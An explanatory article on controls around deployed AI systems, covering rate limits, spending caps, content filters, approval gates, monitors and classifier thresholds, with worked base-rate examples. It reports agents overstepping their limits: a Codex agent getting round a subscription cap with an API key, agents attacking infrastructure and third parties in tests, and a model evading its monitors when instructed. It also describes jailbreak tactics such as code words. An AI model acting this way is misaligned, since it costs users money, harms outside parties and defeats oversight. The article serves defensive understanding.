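# Controls on AI systems in use: rate limits, content filters, approval of actions and abuse detection

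## The path of a request through a live AI system

A company that offers an AI model to the public (its operator) usually runs the model behind other programs that control who may use it, how much, for what purposes and with what effect on the outside world. Rate limits cap how much each user can send. Content filters screen prompts and answers and can block them. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or an automated reviewer allows or refuses it. Abuse detection looks for patterns of forbidden use across conversations, accounts and time. Banks and network administrators used most of these methods before language models existed, and much of the theory for evaluating them comes from fraud and intrusion detection.

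The controls matter more now that models act as well as answer questions, because a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but not a deleted database. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool call is the model's request to run a command, send a message or use another program.

### From the account to the answer

When a user asks a coding agent to repair a program and publish the new version, the operator first checks the user's account. At this point the operator can judge only the user's identity and history, not the content of the request. It can admit the user, refuse, ask for proof of identity or age, or change the settings for everything that follows. The help pages under Anthropic's *Safeguards* list identity verification, age assurance and a verification programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes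 a stricter refusal boundary that the company applies to accounts it rates as higher risk.

The check is weaker when the user comes through another company's product, because the model's developer deals with that company and may know nothing about the user. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore suggests that such companies pass along a hashed ID for each user, a scrambled code that tells users apart without naming them. It also advises the companies to warn, slow or suspend repeat violators themselves.

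A rate limit comes next. It counts requests, or the amount of text in them, regardless of their meaning, so a thousand phishing emails count the same as a thousand poems. It can delay or reject a request, and often uses a token bucket, an allowance that refills steadily and shrinks with each request.

The prompt filter is the first control that examines the content of a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on its Fable 5 model also cover files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic often passes a blocked Fable 5 request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright. A milder step, described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), is to add instructions that steer the answer when a classifier (a program that sorts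 its input into categories, here harmful and harmless) detects a likely request for spam or malware.

The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. Developers train this behaviour into the same model that an attacker is trying to persuade, whereas a filter is a separate program that the attacker must also get past. An operator can tighten a rate limit for one account in an afternoon, but changing what a model has learned takes more training. A model answering one conversation also has no access to the dozens of others that the same person may have open.

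The two approaches work best when they fail on different inputs, so OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers. In OpenAI's tests without production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give help that its operator forbids), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The outer controls would have had to stop the remaining attacks, about one in twelve for Astra. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat GPT models, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary traffic.

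The filter on the answer reads the text as the model produces it and can stop it partway, though the user may already have seen some of it. In OpenAI's version, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity can pause the stream while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. Images are simpler because OpenAI can check the finished image before anyone sees it. An answer filter works better if it also reads the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which seems harmless to a filter that reads only the answer.

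### Actions, records and later review

For a chatbot, the live part of the path ends there. The coding agent goes on to call a tool, read the result and call another, and it may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it finishes. The controls run again on each pass.

The gate handles a tool call mainly according to whether the call changes anything. A read action only fetches information, such as the contents of a file. A write action changes something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file, sending an email or paying a refund. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a coding agent can apply this distinction. Tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control. Most other calls, including shell commands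 and changes outside the folder, go to an automated reviewer.

Web fetches go to the reviewer too. Fetching a page is formally a read action, but an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address it requests. Hostile instructions also reach an agent through what it reads.

An approval gate receives a proposed action, usually with some of the conversation that led to it, and can allow it, refuse it or ask for confirmation. The gate is part of the software around the model, and it asks every time its rule applies, even if the model has concluded that confirmation is unnecessary. A model can also be trained to ask for confirmation, and this is easy to confuse with a gate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on this trained behaviour, with 0.98 out of 1 on confirming financial transactions with the user and 0.93 on a general set of confirmations.

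OpenAI adds a monitor that follows Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur first, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action in advance. After a pause, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops instead.

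Meanwhile, a log records what passes through the system. Operators need the log to reconstruct an incident or connect it with others, though logging prevents nothing by itself. Logs also have gaps. For example, OpenAI retains no data for some customers, under contract. Some API requests also carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation they belong to.

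Later review of these records is needed because a harmful project can consist of harmless-looking parts. OpenAI warns that a user can spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. To find such cases, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of trouble. The operator can then act against the whole account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and describes human review of some flagged content and a route of appeal. The account check then applies the outcome to the user's next request.

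### Four sources of harm

Which of these controls helps depends on the source of the harm. In planning for Astra, OpenAI separated malicious people from unauthorised actions by the model. Anthropic presumed an honest user when writing about a coding agent, and distinguished overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. If mistakes and overeagerness are treated as one, the combined lists give four sources: malicious people, mistakes by the model, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

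A malicious user wants help that the operator forbids. Account checks, rate limits, input and output filters, bans and the model's trained refusals all apply to this user. An approval gate that relies on the user's consent gives no protection here, because the attacker will approve the action.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. The user is the victim, so checking the account reveals nothing wrong, and a ban would punish the wrong party. The useful controls are a filter on incoming material and a gate on whatever the agent tries to do afterwards.

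An agent's mistake or overeager action involves no attacker. An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but without the user's authorisation. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching the machine for other credentials. A plain mistake might be deleting a shared resource in the belief that it was a test copy. Content filters can detect almost nothing in such cases, because the subject is harmless and the command may be identical to a legitimate one except for a name. Protection has to come from the gate, the log and a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, networks and programs that an agent can reach.

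The last source is a model that pursues goals of its own. Refusal training offers little protection against such a model, because training has already failed, so the remaining controls are the gate, the sandbox and the monitor. When Anthropic described its coding agent, it reported that it had not seen this behaviour in practice. OpenAI, however, reported that agents taking a security test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. The company then built a trap to find out whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

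It is hard to say whether an agent that cheats in this way is overeager or has a goal of its own, but a gate can refuse the action in either case. A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning is more vulnerable. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded its internal monitors when instructed to.

### How often an alarm is right

For any of these controls, the catch rate is the share of harmful items it stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it stops. The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic before any control acts, so improving the filter does not change it.

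An operator facing an alarm wants a further number, the probability that the alarm is true. Bayes' theorem supplies it. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are true = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

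| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 5,095 alarms, 95 (1.9%) are true. The rates are realistic, though they come from different systems. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI measured a catch rate of 94.8% for its biology monitoring and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The 0.05% is the share of live traffic at Anthropic that the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues flagged. It serves as a false-alarm rate as long as nearly all traffic is harmless. The 100 harmful exchanges are an assumption.

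Catching more of the harm hardly changes the result. A filter that caught all 100 would still be right in only 2% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level, while catching 95% of the harm, would raise that share to 16%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), reached the same conclusion about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 are traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms.

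The filter in the example can still be useful. An exchange picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, while a flagged one has a chance of about 1 in 54. That is enough to justify a second look, but not a ban. Many operators therefore use a cascade, in which a check that needs more computing examines what a simpler one has flagged. If the second check also caught 95% of the harmful items that reached it and wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so 64% of alarms would be true. This calculation overstates the second check's accuracy, because it assumes that whatever misled the first check will not also mislead the second.

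### Where to set the threshold

Many filters produce a score, and the operator must choose the point at which to act on it. A lower threshold catches more harm and stops more innocent requests. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to choose from the costs of the two errors, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the derivation. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Stopping the item then costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *M*. Stopping is cheaper when

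*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A customer-service agent might propose to pay a $400 refund. Holding up an honest customer costs the company $4 in time and goodwill, and a fraudulent refund costs it the full amount, so holding the refund costs less on average when the chance of fraud is above 4 ÷ 404, or about 1%. If the reviewer puts that chance at 5%, holding the refund costs $3.80 on average and paying it costs $20, so the gate should hold it even though the customer is very probably honest. For a $20 refund, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%, so at the same 5% suspicion the company should pay. Elkan made the same point about banks, which can rationally decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

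Applied to the 1.9% figure, the rule implies that blocking every exchange that sets off that filter is worthwhile overall if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is easily true of missing an exchange that helps with a biological weapon, but not of missing a crude joke.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked queries went to a weaker model, so users still got an answer. This made false alarms less disruptive, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking. In August 2026, the company cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Rather than only moving the threshold, it rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier on them, which can reduce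 false alarms without an equal rise in misses. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give a catch rate for either version.

In practice, the rule's inputs are unreliable. It needs a true probability, but some classifiers produce scores that only rank items from less to more suspicious. Ling and Sheng suggest that operators in this case use labelled examples to find, by trial, the threshold that leads to the least total harm. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a rare catastrophe. The harm from a false alarm also varies. Where people review the alarms, they develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as harmless cases pile up, so each false alarm makes them more likely to approve a case that is actually harmful.

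## Rate limits and spending caps

Rate limits restrict how fast an account can use an AI system, and spending caps restrict the account's monthly bill. OpenAI sets rate limits to hinder abuse, to stop one customer from slowing the service for everyone else, and to protect its servers from overload. Limits that serve all these purposes have to leave room for busy companies, and most are too high to hinder an attacker who needs only a few hundred attempts.

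### How a token bucket works

In a token bucket, each account has a balance of credits. When a request arrives, the program first adds the credits that have built up since the last one:

credits = min(capacity, credits + refill rate × time elapsed)

If the balance covers the amount a request needs, the program subtracts that amount and lets the request through. Otherwise, it refuses the request. The program has to store only two numbers per account, the balance and the time of the last update.

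The capacity limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate limits the steady pace. Suppose the capacity is 60 credits, one credit returns each second and each request uses one credit. A customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once, then one a second. Over any *t* seconds, the customer can send at most 60 + *t* requests.

A fixed window is simpler. The program counts requests and resets the count to zero at fixed times. With a limit of 60 a minute, a customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, for a total of 120 in two seconds. The bucket would have allowed 62. Google's daily quota for its Gemini models uses a fixed window that resets at midnight Pacific time.

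The Claude API uses a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which amounts to a very small bucket. A short burst can then fail even if the customer sends far fewer than 60 requests that minute.

A customer who exceeds a limit receives a web error with the code 429, often with a "retry-after" value that gives the number of seconds to wait. Retrying sooner fails, and at OpenAI it also uses up allowance, because failed requests count towards the limit. OpenAI advises programs to wait longer after each failure and to add a small random delay, so that many clients don't all retry at the same moment. If an application tries six times and the software library beneath it makes three attempts each time, one request can become 18.

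### Which limit a customer reaches first

Providers limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. They measure text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. In November 2026, Anthropic's Start tier allowed 4,000 requests, 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute for Claude Fable 5.2. A request has to stay within all three limits.

Suppose a coding agent sends 20,000 tokens with each request and gets 2,000 back. It can make only 25 requests a minute, because that is all the input limit allows. The output limit would allow 50, and the request limit 4,000.

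Much of an agent's input, such as its instructions and the earlier conversation, repeats from one step to the next. The provider can cache this text, and Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache toward the input limit. If 80% of the input is cached, each request uses only 4,000 tokens of the input allowance, which is then enough for 125 requests a minute. The output allowance is now the tighter limit, at 50 requests a minute. Caching more than half of the input therefore doesn't let this customer send requests any faster, though it still lowers the bill.

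OpenAI instead counts each request as the larger of the prompt's estimated length and the maximum answer length the customer has set. Its lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute for its strongest model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The agent's request would count as 20,000 tokens, so it could run 50 times a minute. If the customer set the maximum answer to the model's full 128,000 tokens, the same request could run only seven times a minute, however short the actual answers were.

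These limits do little to control spending. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so each of the agent's requests costs 30 cents without caching. At 50 requests a minute, the agent costs $900 an hour.

### Tiers, sudden growth and monthly caps

Providers raise the limits as a customer builds up a record of use and payment. The standard limits for Fable 5.2 and Astra are as follows.

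| Provider and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input; 100,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input; 300,000 output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input; 800,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | Set for each organisation |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | Set for each organisation |
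| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | Set for each organisation |

Anthropic says it may place new customers in an Evaluation tier, below Start, as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. A fraudster with a stolen card can spend $1,000 in an afternoon, but the 30-day wait gives the card's owner time to notice the charges.

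Anthropic and OpenAI also limit sudden growth in usage, even for customers within their ordinary limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers who reach a million input tokens a minute should increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, reaching the Grow tier's limit of 40 million would take about two and a half hours. This slows a thief who has stolen a large company's key, although a million input tokens a minute on Astra already costs $10 a minute.

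When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, the API stops serving them until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. At $15 a minute, as in the Astra example, a $500 cap would last 33 minutes. The error is again a 429, but without a retry-after value, and a program that treats it as an ordinary rate limit will keep retrying without success. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate codes for exhausted credit and for the spending limits of an organisation, a project or a single key, so software can distinguish these from temporary rate limits.

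Google also limits how fast customers can spend, to $10 in any ten minutes on the first paid tier and $200 on the higher tiers. A runaway program on the first tier would take more than four hours to reach the $250 monthly cap, which gives the program's owner some chance to notice.

### Why bills run past their caps

A spending cap takes effect only after the provider has counted the spending, so a bill can exceed the cap by roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) says that Google's project caps take about ten minutes to act and that the customer pays for the excess. Google also limits the rate of spending, which should keep the overrun to about $10 on the first paid tier. But one user's report, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop*, describes a bill €138 over an €8 cap, after a research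 agent that had appeared to fail kept running in the background.

The delay is longer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, where billing data can lag by a day. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that had full access to an AWS account and instructions to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers, then duplicated them by repeatedly running its setup template. Its owner found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Other engineers estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

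In another case that InfoQ reported, thieves stole the access keys of a three-person agency and used $14,000 worth of Claude in a day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. AWS logs record a new server or a call to a model within minutes, so an alarm on unusual actions would have gone off long before a spending alarm. A rule against renting large servers would have stopped the DN42 agent at its first step.

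A cap also applies only to the route it is set on. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a developer who posts as dev112 described having ten Codex agents analyse a large batch of images and videos under a ChatGPT subscription. One agent reached the subscription's limit and, instead of stopping, wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use API with a key from the project's settings file. The developer had forbidden it to use the ChatGPT website but had not thought to mention the API. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day, which cost about $453, and also ran up charges at Google through another key in the file. The scripts ran as separate programs, so none of this appeared in Codex's own request log.

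The same developer had set a monthly limit of $600 at OpenAI, but the July bill was $812.47. Dev112 concluded that the limit had worked only as a notification. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let traffic continue, from monthly limits, which block requests only if the customer also turns on enforcement. Keeping the keys out of the agent's folder would have protected the developer more reliably than either an alert or a limit.

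### Limits on what an agent does

Tokens and dollars are poor measures of an agent's effect. An agent can delete a customer's records with a command a dozen tokens long, or read a million tokens and change nothing. Operators can therefore also limit the number of write actions an agent takes.

GitHub has documented one such design, for a system that runs agents on software projects. The agent can only read. It submits the changes it wants, and a separate job checks them and carries them out after the agent has finished. By default, a run can open one issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks), post one comment, propose one code change and add three labels, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. Project owners can change these limits. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a prompt injection causes to flood a project with pointless issues. Because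 the job counts the changes before publishing any, the project's maintainers never see the excess.

Agents that can start other agents need a stricter limit. If every agent started three more, the tenth generation would contain 59,049 agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* sets the default at one new assignment per run, which keeps the chain from branching. GitHub also requires a ten-second wait between assignments and ends an agent's run after 20 minutes unless the owner chooses otherwise.

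Limits on single actions are easy to write but don't cap the total. One example rule from AWS allows only refunds below $1,000, so an agent could pay fifty refunds of $999 without breaking it. The rule is written in Cedar, a language that evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026, AWS introduced an extension called Dogwood to close this gap. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that overspends its budget by placing a series of orders, each below the approval threshold.

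Dogwood can count an agent's earlier actions or add up their amounts. A company could use it to refuse any refund that would bring the past hour's total above $2,000. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* allows a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. The check runs outside the agent's code, so a prompt injection cannot switch it off. But Dogwood's record covers a single session, so an operator who wants a daily total across sessions has to keep it elsewhere.

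The period of a rate limit matters as much as the number of actions it allows. The small open-source library ai-tool-guard gives the example of three deletions a minute, which stops a fast loop but still allows 4,320 deletions a day. The agent framework LangChain can instead cap the calls to a tool per run or per conversation, so an agent can't get more calls by spacing them out.

A circuit breaker stops a program after a set number of failures in a row and keeps it stopped until a waiting period has passed or a person restarts it. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code*, a user reported a large bill from June 2026 after code written by a Google agent kept calling the Gemini API despite repeated errors, with no breaker to stop it. A breaker that counts errors would probably not have stopped the DN42 agent, because its duplicate servers started successfully, but a cap on new servers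 would have. Some operators also stop an agent after its automated reviewer has repeatedly refused its actions.

### What fewer attempts buy

A limit on volume helps most against an attacker who depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
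|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Halving the number of attempts nearly halves the risk at the top of the table but barely reduces it at the bottom, where 5,000 attempts still give a 99.3% chance of success.

Ordinary rate limits still allow an attacker many attempts. Even with the long requests of the Astra example, 1,000 attempts would take 20 minutes and cost $300, and most jailbreak prompts are much shorter. To limit attackers to 100 attempts, an operator would have to restrict all customers to a few requests a day. Limiting only blocked requests is more practical. If a filter blocks every failed attempt and the operator suspends the account after ten blocks, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1%, and few ordinary users would ever reach ten blocks.

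This holds only if the attacker has one account. Ten attempts on each of 100 accounts bring the chance back to 63%, and people trying to copy a model by collecting its answers have spread their requests over thousands of accounts. The formula also treats attempts as independent, so its estimate is too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal and too high for one who repeats the same failed trick.

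When *p* is high, even a strict limit helps little. In the OpenAI test described earlier, 8.5% of the jailbreaks got past Astra's trained refusals. At that rate, eight independent attempts would give an attacker about even odds of getting through at least once. A rate limit therefore helps most when the filter is already hard to get past.

Limits on volume don't protect against a single severe action. An operator can limit both the number and size of refunds, so that an agent issuing at most ten an hour, each below $1,000, can lose less than $10,000 an hour. But an agent can delete a production database in one action or leak a password in one email. To guard against such actions, the operator has to forbid them, restrict their size or hold them for approval.

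### What heavy users lose

Heavy use is weak evidence of bad intent, so these limits also restrict honest customers with a lot of work. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patient records to summarise, each the size of the requests above. At 25 a minute, the work would take 33 hours, but at Astra's prices a $500 monthly cap would stop it after about 1,700 records. Customers who can wait for their answers can partly avoid the rate limits, because both companies accept large batches under separate limits. The spending cap still applies to these batches, though OpenAI charges half price for them.

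Automatic upgrades can also fail. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a customer who had spent nearly $2,000 reported being stuck on Google's first paid tier, where the $250 monthly cap stopped their production service. Another customer, in *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), had moved up to a $2,000 cap but was still locked out more than eight days later, after using about $250. These posts don't establish how often upgrades fail, but they show that a cap meant to limit damage can cause an outage.

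OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects, so one heavy user of a company's product can use up the allowance for everyone else. OpenAI advises companies to set daily, weekly or monthly caps for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review for those who exceed them. Anthropic lets an organisation set lower limits for individual workspaces. If an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, that workspace always leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

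Exempting trusted people is another way to spare heavy users. GitHub lets project owners limit how often each person can start an agent, for instance to five times an hour, but by default the limit does not apply to anyone with permission to change the project's code. These people probably use the agents most, but their accounts are also the most worth stealing, and anyone who stole one would also be exempt from the limit.

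## Content filters on prompts and answers

Unlike a rate limit, a content filter examines the text or image itself and produces a match or a score that the operator can act on. The cheapest filters recognise only items already on a list. Others can recognise a harmful request in new wording, but checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the one answering could double the cost of the service.

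### Hash matching and blocklists

An operator can find known images of child sexual abuse by computing a hash, a short code derived from a file, for each uploaded image. It looks up the hash in a database from an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so it does not need its own copies of the illegal images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and treat two images as the same if their hashes are close enough. The method misses any image that is not in the database, including one that an image model has just generated.

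A blocklist checks text for listed words or patterns. It takes very little compute to run, and an operator can change it in minutes. It works well for exact strings, such as a leaked password or the address of a site that spreads malware, but poorly for topics. A list that includes "kill" blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a process, yet misses a threat phrased in other words or in a language the list doesn't cover.

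### Trained classifiers and models that read a policy

A small trained classifier takes in text and returns a score for each category of harm, such as self-harm or violence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers usually label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the policy itself. It is fast and takes little compute to run, but changing the policy means collecting new labels and training again.

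Such a classifier can also learn the topic instead of the rule. If nearly every training example about hacking is harmful, the word "exploit" may be enough to trigger it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight filter for prompts, points out that a category such as cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate requests. The filter's developers therefore wrote down what falls on each side of every boundary before generating any training data.

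Some content filters are models that take a written policy along with the content to be checked, and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating, then edit the rule and use the new version on the next post. How well the filter works depends on how well the policy is written, and the reasoning it gives doesn't always reflect how it applied the policy.

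OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI based them on, scored 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, because a filter that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

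On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, the two models had similar F1 scores, 79.3% for the larger and 79.9% for the smaller. F1 combines the share of toxic queries that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than either model.

Reasoning also takes computing power, and in some launches OpenAI spent as much as 16% of all computing on Safety Reasoner. To reduce this use in areas such as biology, the company has small classifiers pick out everything on the topic and sends only that to the reasoning model. It sometimes runs the review alongside the answer so that the user doesn't have to wait, but some harmful text may then get through before the review finishes.

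### Linear probes

A linear probe costs far less because it reuses work the main model has already done. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%.

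Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the same token through a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a standalone classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

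Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an API cannot add a probe. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so a new model needs a new probe. A probe returns a number without a reason, which makes a disputed decision harder to explain to a user.

### Screening an answer while the model writes it

Checking an answer only once it is complete delays text that users expect to see immediately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic filter that checks the answer as it is generated. After each token, the filter estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold.

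The operator can hold each token until the filter has scored it, to keep the start of a harmful answer from reaching the user. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the delay for a probe at the AI company Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four graphics processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut that loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware, so output per processor was about 20% lower than without the probe.

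Because one alarm ends the answer, a thousand-token answer gives the filter a thousand chances to stop it by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score doesn't set off the alarm. In live use, they instead use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

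Training labels create another difficulty because each covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by *e*<sup>score</sup>. In a harmful exchange, a token that scores 4 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −2, so the opening has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises even a single confident false alarm, which would also be a serious error in live use.

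The software that stops the answer has to work too. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have defeated the filter completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

### From a written constitution to a trained filter

Anthropic's filters are called Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes how to obtain or purify restricted chemicals.

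Anthropic turns this list into training data using a language model that was not trained to refuse requests. The model writes prompts for every category on both sides, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model playing the attacker invents new jailbreaks. Finally, Anthropic adds harmless prompts from contractors and trains the classifier on all of this data.

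The permitted list is meant to prevent false alarms. Without harmless chemistry in the training data, a classifier could do well by flagging all chemistry. The method also makes changes easier than hand labelling does, because when a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a line to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

The prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. But it was hard to defeat. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and found none.

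The improved 2025 version was practical enough to deploy. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

People did better against the filter than the results from machine-written prompts might suggest. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a model it protected. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

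### Why the 2026 version reads both sides

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, so it was vulnerable to code words like the "food flavorings" mentioned earlier. Other attacks split up the request and disguised the answer in ways that did not depend on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these attacks and found that they made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

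The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches, each time together with the prompt. This raised the computation needed for filtering by half, because a larger model now read the answers. Two further redesigns reduced it. The table compares all four systems. A failure is classed as serious if a single attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

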